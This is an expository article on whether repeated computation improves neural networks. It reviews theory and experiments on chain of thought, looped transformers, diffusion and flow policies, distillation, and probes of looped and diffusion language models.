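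Even pairing doesn't help in some environments. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size solves it, even when the number of layers may grow as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the input size. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, according to a table with eight entries. Predicting one cell many rows later is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so a general shortcut would give shortcuts for all of those problems. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate a computer, so the paper argues that predicting mechanical systems is inherently serial.

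These results concern the hardest cases, as Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge. A billiard table that imitates a computer needs very precise placement, and an approximate method may be good enough for ordinary scenes. Their discussion of video is more useful for world models. If a model keeps the full state of a scene, including the position and speed of each object, predicting the next moment takes little computation. It needs a long calculation only if it loses track of something, such as a ball that has rolled behind a sofa, and must replay everything since the ball was last visible. In this case, storing the state well helps more than a deeper network.

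### Writing down intermediate results

In a chain of thought, a model can write down the coin's position after each rearrangement. Each pass then only needs to read the last recorded position, look up one rearrangement and write the new position.

Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much this adds for an input of length $n$. If the chain has about $\log n$ tokens, the model gains little, and they know of no specific problem that such a short chain helps to solve. With about $n$ tokens, a transformer can follow any environment that has a fixed, finite set of states and moves between them according to its inputs, such as the five cups. If the chain's length can be any fixed power of $n$, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues similarly show that $T$ tokens of reasoning let a transformer of constant depth match any circuit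 with $T$ gates, for example by writing the gates' values one after another.

So repetition does remove the limit, at least in theory. The proofs use weights constructed by hand, so they do not show that training will find suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also need small changes to the standard transformer, such as a more flexible form of normalisation.

Li and colleagues tested trained networks on four tasks: modular addition, composing permutations (the cup problem), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit of logic gates. Modular addition is in TC0, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form, deciding whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. On the other three tasks, networks without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed altogether, while networks with one succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers. This pattern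 matches the theory closely, but the networks that wrote chains were also trained on worked steps, so they had more instruction as well as more computation.

### Following a map, one step or many at a time

A looped model runs its layers repeatedly without writing any output between passes. Suppose it is given the map 1→3, 3→2, 2→4, 4→1 and must find where three steps from 1 lead. The direct method keeps the current position in the hidden state and does one lookup per loop, reaching 3, then 2, then 4. With this method, a thousand steps would take a thousand loops.

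The network can work faster by first applying the map to itself, which gives a table of where two steps lead from each place, and then applying that table to itself to get four steps.

| Start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

To take three steps from 1, we can take two steps to reach 2, then one more to reach 4. About ten rounds of doubling are enough for a thousand steps. However, each round must update the whole table, while the direct method stores only one place. This hardly matters for a small map, but a row of 100 cells under Rule 110 has $2^{100}$ possible states, and no network could hold a table with that many entries.

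In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied how trained networks do this task. They gave small transformers a cycle of 16 places as a shuffled list of links, with a starting place and a number of steps from 1 to 15. Since 12 steps forward lead to the same place as 4 steps back, no question requires more than 8 steps. One network ran a block of four layers eight times, and another had 32 separate layers. Both have a serial depth of 32 layers, but the looped network has an eighth of the parameters. The table shows how many training runs solved all 15 distances.

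| Training | Four layers, eight loops | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not run | 2 of 5 |

With a suitable learning rate, the ordinary network does nearly as well, so it has enough depth for the task. Looping made the solution easier to find across a wider range of settings. On cycles of 32 places, where going backwards no longer helps, one of the three looped networks learned the first six distances, another learned one, and the third learned none. Each of the three ordinary networks learned only one. The looped networks' small lead rests on a single run.

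The looped networks mostly used the direct method. Probes trained to read the places along the route found that they appeared one after another over successive loops. A network with 16 loops of two layers advanced about one step per loop in two of the three runs shown, and it went forward through all 12 steps even when going 4 steps back would have been quicker. A network with only four loops of eight layers made several steps within a loop, but it may not have used doubling, since eight layers leave room for several ordinary lookups. By contrast, when the ordinary network was trained at the learning rate where it succeeded, the probes on a four-step question found only the starting place in the first 25 layers, then all three intermediate places and the answer between layers 26 and 30.

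Sesodia and colleagues also showed that the looped network uses part of its hidden state to reach its answer. They copied that part over from a question with the same map but a different starting place, then let the remaining loops run. In two of three runs, a copy made after the second loop or later always led to the other question's answer. In the third run, this happened only after the sixth loop.

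The state may hold more than the current place. If it held only that, copying the state from a question with a different map should make the network continue from the copied place along the map in its own question. That happened in only one of five runs. The networks are also tiny, with at most 26 million parameters, and the task has a known correct place at every step. Large looped language models trained on ordinary text have shown much less of this step-by-step pattern.

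### Whether denoising steps count

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that continuous diffusion models do not get the same benefit as from a chain of thought, even though they also run a network many times. Their theorem applies when a single pass of the network lies in TC0 and the network accurately estimates the direction from noise to data. It also requires that the number of dimensions of the set of valid outputs stay bounded as the problem grows. Under these conditions, any problem the model solves is in TC0, however many denoising steps it takes.

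The proof uses an existing bound on the sampling error:

$$\text{error}\le c\left(\frac{d\,(\log T)^3}{T}+\epsilon\sqrt{\log T}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $d$ is the dimension of the set of valid outputs, $\epsilon$ is the network's average error in estimating the direction, and $c$ is a constant. If $d$ is fixed and $\epsilon$ is small, some fixed $T$ brings the error below one half for problems of every size. The model then gives the right answer more than half the time after a constant number of passes, and a constant number of TC0 passes is still in TC0. To remove the randomness, the proof uses a majority vote over many copies with different random seeds, which adds one more layer of gates.

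The ideal first prediction from pure noise is the average of all valid outputs. If a question has only one answer, that average is the answer, so a perfect denoiser solves the problem on its first pass and the later steps have nothing left to compute.

But this also weakens the theorem as a limit on real models. If a problem is too hard for one pass, no network of fixed depth can be accurate enough to meet the theorem's conditions, and the theorem does not limit what an inaccurate network can compute over many steps. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) shows that repeated denoising can simulate any computer program if the network need not match any data distribution. By analogy with looped transformers, *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) places continuous diffusion in TC1, where the number of layers may grow with $\log n$. These results are compatible with the theorem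 because they concern what some network could compute when repeated, while the theorem concerns accurate denoisers. Training rewards accuracy, though, so there is no obvious reason it would produce a model that uses its steps as a general-purpose computer.

The practical evidence is suggestive at best. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out that image quality stops improving at about 300 steps, that estimates of depth in a scene hardly differ between 5 and 100 steps, and that distilled models need only a few steps. But we would see the same results if these tasks didn't need long calculations. Liu also cites a more relevant case, a diffusion model for sudoku. When it denoised all the digits together, it solved easy puzzles but failed on hard ones, and it did best when it denoised one digit at a time. Sudoku requires chains of deductions, so we would expect this if refining the whole grid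 at once is a poor substitute for working through them.

Masked diffusion can avoid this problem because the model can choose which tokens to fill first. Svete and Sabharwal prove that if the order is random and every prediction is perfect, masked diffusion can compute nothing beyond AC0. As before, this is because the model must be able to predict the final answer while everything else is still hidden. They then drop both assumptions and consider an idealised model that first fills the easy positions with intermediate results and leaves the answer until last.

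With this freedom, masked diffusion becomes almost equivalent to a padded looped transformer, which is a looped model with blank positions after its input to use as working space. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) treats the blanks as extra width and the loops as extra depth. In masked diffusion, the masked tokens serve as the blanks and the denoising steps as the loops. The main drawback of replacing loops with denoising is that it needs more space, because the model must spread each hidden vector over several tokens. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines the two by looping over the masked positions within each denoising pass, before the model fills in any tokens.

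Masked diffusion can be far quicker than a chain of thought on problems that split into parts. It can combine the cup rearrangements in pairs, so the number of steps grows with $\log n$ instead of $n$. It has no such advantage on inherently serial problems, where Svete and Sabharwal expect autoregressive models to be more efficient because those models can reuse their cached activations.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, reach similar conclusions using a standard model of parallel computers. Masked diffusion can match the best parallel running time, but only if the text is long enough to hold every intermediate result, because tokens are permanent once written. They also show that generating in any order adds little by itself. A left-to-right model that writes one token at a time, with the same architecture and the same supply of masks, can do the same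 computation by writing each token along with its position. Masked diffusion is faster because it fills many positions at once. If the model can also erase tokens and reuse the space, it can solve much harder problems in a text of the same length, though it may need very many steps.

| Procedure | Steps for an input of length $n$ | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer pass | 1 | At most TC0 |
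| Chain of thought | About $n$ | Any environment with a fixed, finite set of states |
| Chain of thought | Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P |
| Masked diffusion, chosen order | Constant | AC0 |
| Masked diffusion, chosen order | About $\log n$ | Any environment with a fixed, finite set of states |
| Accurate continuous diffusion, output dimension fixed | Any number | At most TC0 |

The rows differ in their assumptions about numerical precision, so the small difference between AC0 and TC0 matters little here. The theorems' different assumptions about the network matter more. The masked diffusion results assume the best possible weights and a perfect choice of order. They also supply the network with some positional arithmetic, such as remainders after division, that it could not compute itself. Svete and Sabharwal ran no experiments, and they suspect that this kind of planning would be hard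 for transformers to learn.

### Smaller jobs for each pass

Even when a system uses its steps well, its network need not have a richer world model. If a model writes down the coin's position after every rearrangement of the cups, its activations need to represent only the last position and the effect of one rearrangement at a time. To answer in a single pass, a network would have to represent the combined effect of many rearrangements, which is arguably a richer internal model. The iterative system can follow the cups for much longer, partly because each pass has less to represent.

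## Whether the training or the repetition brings the gain

If a diffusion model outperforms a single-pass network, the reason could be that it was trained on partly finished outputs or that it makes repeated passes when it generates. Researchers can separate the two by changing how many passes a trained model makes, by adding a loop to a single-pass model, or by training a network to reproduce in one pass what another produces in many.

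### Robot policies trained both ways

The most thorough experiments of this kind come from robotics. A policy is a network that turns an observation $o$, such as a camera image, into an action $a$, usually a short sequence of movements. In behaviour cloning, the network learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. Flow policies, which refine random noise into an action, are reputed to imitate better than policies trained by regression. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Much Ado About Noising* that earlier comparisons were unfair because the flow policies also had newer architectures.

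They compared regression policies with flow policies on 28 benchmarks, which ranged from pushing a T-shaped block into place to tasks that need very precise positioning. For most of these, they used both methods to train three architectures, each with about 20 million parameters. They also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, on 130 tasks. The regression policies used the same networks as the flow policies, with zeros in place of the noise and the noise level, and produced their output in one pass. The flow policies took nine steps, by which point their performance had levelled off.

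With the best architecture for each method, flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks. On the four groups of tasks reported for π0, regression succeeded in 93%, 95%, 97% and 78% of attempts, and flow in 97%, 95%, 96% and 82%. The large gaps were on tasks that demand precision, and their size depended on the architecture. On Tool-Hang, the most demanding of these, flow averaged 75% and regression 39% with one architecture, but 70% and 64% with another. On Transport, a long task that needs careful coordination, regression from camera images beat flow with one architecture, 87% to 77%.

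Pan and colleagues found little sign that the remaining gaps arise because regression averages the different ways people demonstrate a task, which is the usual explanation. When they drew 64 actions from a flow policy and carried out the average, success on Tool-Hang fell only from 80% to 76%. If the policy had been choosing between distinct movements, averaging them should have lowered success much more.

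To remove the ambiguity altogether, they then ran a trained flow policy with its starting noise fixed at zero, so that it always responded to the same observation in the same way, and used recordings of its runs as new demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by people | 78% | 58% |
| Deterministic expert | 72% | 64% |

Flow still did better when every observation had a single right answer, so averaging cannot fully explain its advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, which suggests that averaging mattered more than Pan and colleagues' conclusions imply. The new demonstrations also came from a flow policy, which may make them easier for another flow policy to imitate.

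Another possible explanation is that repetition lets a policy respond more sharply to small changes in what it observes, as a deeper network can. Pan and colleagues prove that this benefit is limited when the actions for each observation cluster around a single peak. Let $L$ be the most that the ideal flow direction can change per unit of change in the observation. Then the final action can change by at most

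$$L\sqrt{1+1/\kappa}$$

per unit, even after infinitely many steps. Here $\kappa$ measures how tightly the actions cluster, and for a bell-shaped distribution $1/\kappa$ is the variance. If the expert always does the same thing, the variance is zero and repetition adds nothing to the limit. The trained flow policies were in fact less sensitive than the regression policies, with average scores of 1.41 and 1.71 on Tool-Hang. Sensitivity is different from serial computation, however, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the results on chain of thought.

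### A policy with two passes

To find out which parts of flow training matter, Pan and colleagues built a *minimal iterative policy*. Its network $\pi_\theta$ has three inputs: the observation, a draft of the action, and a number that indicates how finished the draft is. With $\varepsilon$ for random noise, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi_\theta(o,0,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert \pi_\theta(o,\,0.9a+0.1\varepsilon,\,0.9)-a\rVert^2\right].$$

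The first term is ordinary regression from a blank draft. The second trains the network to recover the demonstrated action from a slightly noisy copy. In use there is no noise. The policy computes a first guess and then feeds it back as the draft:

$$\hat a_0=\pi_\theta(o,0,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi_\theta(o,\,0.9\,\hat a_0,\,0.9).$$

This policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so it cannot represent a choice between several actions. Even so, it roughly matched the nine-step flow policies across the benchmarks. Pan and colleagues then removed parts of the training. The table gives success rates on Tool-Hang over the three architectures.

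| Training | Passes in use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal iterative policy | 2 | 80% |
| Second pass learns from the network's own first guess plus noise | 2 | 64% |
| Both passes supervised, no noise | 2 | 54% |
| Noise as the draft, one pass supervised | 1 | 54% |
| Same network as the row above, run repeatedly | 9 | 52% |
| Noise, but only the second pass supervised | 2 | 42% |

Neither noise nor supervised iteration helped by itself. Across the harder tasks, noise alone did about as well as regression, and supervised iteration without noise did worse.

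The second pass needs noise in its training drafts. If the draft were always exactly $0.9a$, the network could learn to divide by 0.9 and ignore the observation. In use, it would then pass on any error in the first guess. With noise in the draft, the network has to use the observation to correct it. Pan and colleagues give a related explanation, that noise trains the network on a range of drafts around the right action, including ones that resemble an imperfect first guess.

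Running the same trained network for different numbers of passes separates the effects of training and repetition most clearly. With one architecture, the minimal policy succeeded in 50% of Tool-Hang attempts after one pass and 74% after two, while ordinary regression reached 46%. So the extra training did little for the first pass, and most of the gain came from the second. The gain still required that training, since repeating the network in the fifth row of the table achieved nothing. The flow policy needed more passes, succeeding in 32% of attempts after one, 55% after three and 66% after nine.

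These averages vary considerably between experiments. In the paper's main comparison, regression and the minimal policy both average 64% with the same architecture on the same task. The other two architectures show large differences in that comparison, 88% against 39% and 69% against 36%, so the overall result does not depend on this architecture.

### Plausible actions and internal representations

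All the methods had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, so imitation accuracy alone does not explain why some policies did better. Pan and colleagues looked at states slightly off the demonstrated path, where a robot ends up after small mistakes. They collected the expert's actions at neighbouring states and measured how far the policy's action lay outside the space those actions span. They call staying close to this space *manifold adherence*.

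Suppose the expert always pushes a peg straight down when near a hole, but at various speeds. A policy adheres perfectly if it also pushes straight down, even at the wrong speed, but not if it drifts sideways. This could explain why adherence matters most for precise tasks, since a peg that moves down slowly can still enter the hole, but one that moves sideways cannot. The flow policy and the minimal policy strayed less than the others. It is unclear why, because regression on the same actions should also learn which directions are plausible. Pan and colleagues leave this question open, and they call the link between adherence and success a conjecture.

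These results only measure actions, so the second pass might use a more accurate representation of the peg and the hole, or it might use the same representation and benefit from having a draft to correct. The 50% success rate after one pass slightly favours the second explanation. Both passes share the same weights, so if training on noisy drafts had greatly improved the network's representation of the scene, the first pass should have improved too. A more direct test would be to train probes to predict the objects' positions from the regression policy's activations and from the minimal policy's activations on each pass.

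Some evidence suggests that iterative training changes a network's features when its targets keep moving. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that predicts future reward. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains it towards targets that depend on its own predictions for later states, so the targets shift as it learns. According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), critics that refine their prediction in several steps have features that adapt more easily to new targets, and they predict future reward better. But more adaptable features do not necessarily represent more of the environment. The benefit also may not carry over to behaviour cloning, where the targets are fixed.

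### Adding a loop to image generators

If repetition helps, adding a loop to a model that lacks one should improve it. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *RRFC*, tried this with six image generators. Three work in a single pass. The other three already iterate internally: two are diffusion models, and one, called DEQ, repeats a layer until its output settles. Hassani and colleagues fed each finished image back to the generator $G$ as an extra input and had it produce another:

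$$x^{(k)}=G(c,\,x^{(k-1)}),$$

where $c$ is the original input, such as a sketch, and the feedback is blank for the first image. They trained the single-pass generators on three passes in a row and compared every pass with the target image. An added penalty discouraged any pass that was worse than the one before.

Each generator filled holes in photographs, turned sketches into faces, and turned maps of street scenes, with regions marked as road, car and so on, into photographs. The table gives the number of statistically significant changes in the main score for each task.

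| Generators | Better | Worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass (9 settings) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Internally iterative (9 settings) | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The single-pass generators gained more often, which fits the idea that they had more to gain from repetition. All three of DEQ's results are in the last column. Of the two diffusion models, one improved on holes and got worse on faces, and the other did the reverse.

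The task mattered more than the type of generator. Four of the six generators improved at filling holes and three at faces, but all six scored lower on street scenes, five of them significantly. The street-scene score depends on whether a separate network can recover the original map from the generated photograph. On average, the generated photographs became 20% more similar in structure to the real ones, so the loop improved what its training rewarded. Hassani and colleagues report that choosing the checkpoint and number of passes by a different criterion reversed the effect on street scenes. Still, the arrangement of roads and cars is the closest thing in this study to the state of an environment, and repetition made it harder to recover by the main measure.

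The looped generators also used more computation than the originals, both in training and in use. The study has no control that uses the same computation in another way, so it can't show that the feedback itself caused the gains. Quality levelled off after three to five passes and held steady up to ten. Hassani and colleagues removed one component at a time from a single-pass generator and found that supervision over several passes mattered most, which is consistent with the robot results.

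### Compressing many steps into one

Distillation removes the repetition from a model that relies on it. In the simplest version described in *The paradox of diffusion distillation* (Dieleman, 2024), a trained diffusion model (the teacher) turns many samples of noise into images, and a second network of the same architecture (the student) learns to produce the same image from each noise sample in one pass. The teacher must add no further noise along the way, so that each noise sample leads to exactly one image.

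This requirement also makes the student's task possible. Suppose the only valid outputs are −1 and +1, equally likely, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is a single number. Over many small steps, a flow model maps every positive $\varepsilon$ to +1 and every negative one to −1. The teacher's pairing gives the student one right answer for each input, which depends only on the sign of $\varepsilon$. The student therefore doesn't have to average over the two outcomes, as a flow model stopped after one step does.

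Running the teacher from start to finish for every training example takes a lot of compute. Progressive distillation avoids this by training a student to do two of the teacher's steps in one, then using that student as the next teacher. Six rounds reduce 64 steps to one.

Consistency models use a different shortcut. Let $x_s$ be the point that the teacher's path reaches at level $s$, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image. A consistency model $f$ predicts the end of the path from any point on it, so neighbouring points must give the same answer:

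$$f(x_s,s)=f(x_{s+\Delta},\,s+\Delta),\qquad f(x_1,1)=x_1.$$

In training, the teacher takes one small step from $x_s$ to $x_{s+\Delta}$, and the student learns to give the same prediction at both points. The second equation sets the prediction for finished images, and training extends it backwards along the path to pure noise.

Flow maps generalise this to jumps between any two levels. Dieleman (2026), in *Learning the integral of a diffusion model*, defines them by adding up the directions $v$ that a diffusion model would follow:

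$$F(x_s,s,r)=x_s+\int_s^r v(x_u,u)\,du.$$

Setting $r=1$ gives a consistency model, and $F(\varepsilon,0,1)$ produces an image from noise in one pass. One way to train a flow map is to require that two consecutive jumps end in the same place as a single jump over the same distance, so that $F(F(x_s,s,r),r,q)=F(x_s,s,q)$.

By early 2024, distilled models could produce high-resolution images in one to four steps. One of them, SDXL Turbo, was fast enough to update a picture while the user typed. But *The paradox of diffusion distillation* notes that using so few steps almost always reduces quality somewhat. Images may be blurry or have sharp but less realistic detail, which is most noticeable in faces. Training the student against a second network, itself trained to tell generated images from real ones, keeps the detail sharp but usually makes the images less varied.

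Pan and colleagues' robot experiments measure the loss in another setting. The table gives average success rates for a single architecture. Both distilled policies are types of flow map, trained by different methods.

| Policy | Passes | Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | Transport, skilled demonstrators | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 9 | 40% | 73% | 70% |
| Distilled, Lagrangian map | 2 | 32% | 68% | 52% |
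| Distilled, consistency trajectory | 2 | 32% | 63% | 37% |
| Minimal iterative policy | 2 | 46% | 69% | 64% |
| Regression | 1 | 16% | 55% | 64% |

The distilled policies kept most of the flow policy's advantage over regression on Transport but fell below regression on Tool-Hang. The minimal policy, which had no teacher, did better than both of them on all three tasks. The distilled policies may have performed worse on these tasks because they reproduced the whole range of the teacher's actions when one good action would have been enough.

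### Whether iteration is needed only for learning

When a student network succeeds, a network with only as many layers as one step of its teacher can do the teacher's full task in a single pass. This suggests that iteration is needed only to find a good solution, and that a single pass can then carry it out. LeCun's plan to train a one-pass policy on actions found by search relies on the same idea.

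One objection is that the student depends on its teacher. Dieleman calls a distilled model an "existence proof", which shows that such a model is possible but doesn't rule out a shorter way to get it. Consistency models can be trained from scratch, but this tends to work less well. Dieleman adds in a later article that all known ways of training flow maps build on the local directions of a diffusion model, even when there is no separate teacher.

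We would expect this dependence if iteration matters for learning, so it does not refute the inference. But it limits the inference to inputs like those covered in training, because on an unusual input the teacher can still run its steps, while the student has only the mapping it learned.

The amount of computation is a more serious problem, since a single-pass student may fail on inputs that need a longer calculation than one pass allows. The success of distilled image models is little evidence that students can overcome this, because accurate diffusion models gain little serial computation from their steps. Chain of thought is a harder test because its steps do add serial computation.

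The simplest way to train a chain of thought into a single pass is to have a model write out its reasoning and answers, discard the reasoning, and train a student to give each answer straight after the question. A more gradual method starts with a model that writes the full chain and removes a little more of the beginning of the chain at each stage of training. The model then has to do the missing steps in its activations and write out the rest.

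Either method can work only if the problem has a shortcut that fits into the student's layers. For the 1,000 rearrangements of five cups, the student would have to combine them in pairs, a method that isn't in the teacher's step-by-step chain. A long run of Rule 110 probably has no shortcut.

A student could therefore match its teacher's average score on a test of mostly short problems and still fail on the long ones. Comparing their accuracy at each length of the teacher's chain would reveal this. If the student's accuracy drops as the chains get longer and the teacher's does not, the teacher still needs its steps when it answers.

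## What has been found inside the networks

Several research groups have compared hidden activations in language models, looped models, and generators of images, video and human motion. They mostly studied networks that others had trained. These networks differ in data, size and design as well as in whether they iterate.

### Language models with and without diffusion training

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of language model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is autoregressive, and LLaDA was trained with masked diffusion from the start. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and was then trained with diffusion, so it can show whether a network's internal organisation depends on its latest training objective or its starting point.

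Their main measure is how much each layer changes the direction of a token's hidden vector. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, the cosine similarity

$$\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}$$

is 1 when the next layer leaves the direction unchanged. In LLaDA it stays above 0.95 for roughly the first 13 of 32 layers, and the largest changes come in the last eight. Qwen2.5 has no such plateau, and some of its layers make larger changes as early as layer 2. Dream follows Qwen2.5 closely through the whole network, despite its diffusion training.

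Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring tokens within a layer. These vectors are similar in the first half of LLaDA's layers, but differ substantially at every depth in Qwen2.5 and Dream. Goel and colleagues call LLaDA's representations more "global", meaning that each vector draws on the whole text instead of mainly on recent tokens. Similarity is weak evidence for this, because two vectors can also be alike when neither contains much information yet.

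To measure how much the similar layers contribute, the researchers removed those that changed the vectors least, never two adjacent ones, and ran the models on two mathematics and two programming tests. The table gives the average share of the original score that remained.

| Model | 2 layers removed | 4 removed | 6 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Dream, base | 78% | 65% | 17% |
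| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 85% | 43% | 5% |

LLaDA's performance barely drops when layers are removed, while the other models' performance collapses. Goel and colleagues infer that diffusion training makes layers redundant, and that it partly did so in Dream. The claim about Dream rests on comparing its base version with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. When both models are instruction-tuned and missing four layers, Dream does worse than Qwen2.5, so the table doesn't clearly show that diffusion training made Dream more robust.

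Redundancy is also a questionable sign of a richer representation, since a layer the network can do without adds little. But LLaDA's early layers do contribute. With eight layers removed, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics if the removed layers were spread out, but only 40% if neighbouring layers could be removed together.

The three families are similar in size, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 learned from different data and, unlike Qwen2.5, LLaDA reads the text on both sides of each position. Dream had the same kind of two-sided training as LLaDA and still lacks the plateau, so neither two-way attention nor a diffusion loss is enough to produce one in a network that started out autoregressive. LLaDA was the only model in the comparison trained with diffusion from the start, so the plateau could come from that training or from something else specific to LLaDA.

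### What later denoising steps add

If repeated passes build up a representation, properties of the text should become easier to decode from the network's activations as denoising proceeds. Lu (2026) tested this on LLaDA in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, using passages of 10 to 25 tokens with 40% of the tokens masked. LLaDA filled in the masked tokens over 32 steps. At each step, linear probes predicted the missing token, its part of speech and its broad semantic category from the last layer's activations at the masked positions.

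| Probe target | Accuracy at first step | Accuracy at last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Semantic category | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Lu describes a coarse-to-fine pattern, but all three rows rise by only two or three points. The broad labels are easier to read throughout, and nearly everything these probes can find is already present after one pass. The exact-token probe's task was also harder, because a third of the tokens in its test never appeared in its training data.

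On average, LLaDA's prediction for a number stopped changing after 3.4 steps and its prediction for a punctuation mark after about five. In a representative run, the model's confidence rose faster than its accuracy, and the average gap between them grew from 0.03 at the first step to 0.42 at the end.

Lu also re-masked 20% of the tokens partway through and let the model continue. Re-masking at step 2 lowered final accuracy by about 3 points, with nearly all of the loss at positions Lu had not re-masked. Re-masking around the middle of the run caused the largest loss, 11 points, almost all of it at the re-masked positions. Positions seem to influence each other early on, and each seems to be mostly settled by the middle. But 60% of the short passage was visible from the start, which may have left little to work out over many steps. A puzzle that needs a chain of deductions could give quite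 different results.

### Reading looped models loop by loop

The small looped networks described earlier followed a route through their hidden states, often moving one place per loop. Ouro and Huginn are looped language models trained on ordinary text, and they differ in almost every way that might matter.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Looped part | All 48 layers | 4 layers, with 2 fixed layers before and 2 after |
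| Number of loops | 4 | Adjustable, 16 in the study below |
| Where the training loss applies | After every loop | After the final layer only |
| Input fed in again at each loop | No | Yes |

The simplest way to read such a model is the logit lens, which applies the output layer to an intermediate state and lists the most likely words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried this on Huginn, along with a variant that first passes the state through Huginn's closing layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that the two readouts disagreed systematically and gave little evidence of an interpretable chain of thought. A failure like this might only mean that intermediate states encode information differently from final ones.

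Wang and Reid use a method that translates between the codes. For the state $h_v$ at one layer and the state $h_t$ at a later one, they compute

$$J_v=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right],$$

averaged over 1,000 passages of text. Each entry of this matrix gives the average effect of a small change in one number of $h_v$ on one number of $h_t$. Multiplying a state by $J_v$ estimates what it will contribute to the later state, and the output layer turns the result into words. To apply this to a looped network, Wang and Reid treat every run of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 and Huginn 68. The same matrix supplies a direction for each word, and they use these directions to insert or remove a concept.

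When Ouro is prompted for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the readout in the first loop gives words such as "boots" and "footwear". From the second loop on, it gives "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt. For an easier question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranks first by the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears at the end of loop 2, and the answer settles only in loop 4. On ordinary text, Ouro's top prediction after loop 3 matches its final one for 92% of tokens.

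"Italy" is readable in both the second and third loops, but when Wang and Reid used the matrix to carry the second loop's state over to the third, the concept kept only about a tenth of its strength, while the state as a whole kept between 27% and 46%. They conclude that each loop destroys the concept and the next one derives it again. They attribute this to the training loss after every loop, which forces the state into a form that the output layer can read as the next word, so the following loop has to convert it back.

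The information seems to cross the boundary between loops in a form that an averaged linear map cannot capture, so "destroys" is probably too strong. Ouro does not receive the prompt again, so whatever loop 3 needs to reconstruct "Italy" must be in the states that loop 2 passes on. The removal experiments support this. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction during loop 2, Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers. When they removed the ten directions that best described the state, it kept 6, while removing ten arbitrary word directions left at least 87% of answers intact.

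In another test, researchers replaced one concept with another partway through the computation, such as one country with another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they maintained the change through loops 2 to 4, but in 21% when they made it only in loop 2. When the loop 2 change failed, the new answer typically reached seventh place by the end of that loop and fell to 44th by loop 4, while the original returned to first, so later loops can undo an edit. The same test succeeded in 42% of trials on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with ten times as many parameters. Looping did not make Ouro's output depend more strongly on its intermediate concepts.

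Huginn behaves differently. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" becomes readable by the second or third recurrence and remains so through all 16. Huginn may store the answer or recompute it at each recurrence from the input it keeps receiving. Wang and Reid tested this by weakening that input partway through. On all eight prompts, the predicted next word changed when they reduced the input to a quarter of its strength or less, even if only for the last four recurrences. That result alone is ambiguous, because Huginn was never trained on weakened input and might simply have failed.

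In their other test, which avoids this problem, they switched partway through the recurrences to a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer matched the new prompt in all 30 cases, including those where the switch came after 12 recurrences. The old answer faded within about two recurrences. Huginn therefore retains earlier results only briefly and keeps recomputing the same answer.

For Huginn, then, further loops mostly maintain an answer it has already reached. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) gives similar evidence from the keys and values, the vectors that attention reads. These change less with each step and approach a fixed point, over as many as 32 recurrences in Huginn and over the four loops in Ouro. But further loops in Ouro can still change the content. On another version of the boot riddle that asks about the time before 2002, the tempting answer "euro" peaked in loop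 2 and then declined, while "Italy" grew stronger with every loop. Ouro correctly answered "lira". Huginn answered "euro", and "Italy" and related words hardly appeared at any depth, so 16 recurrences did not supply the missing inference.

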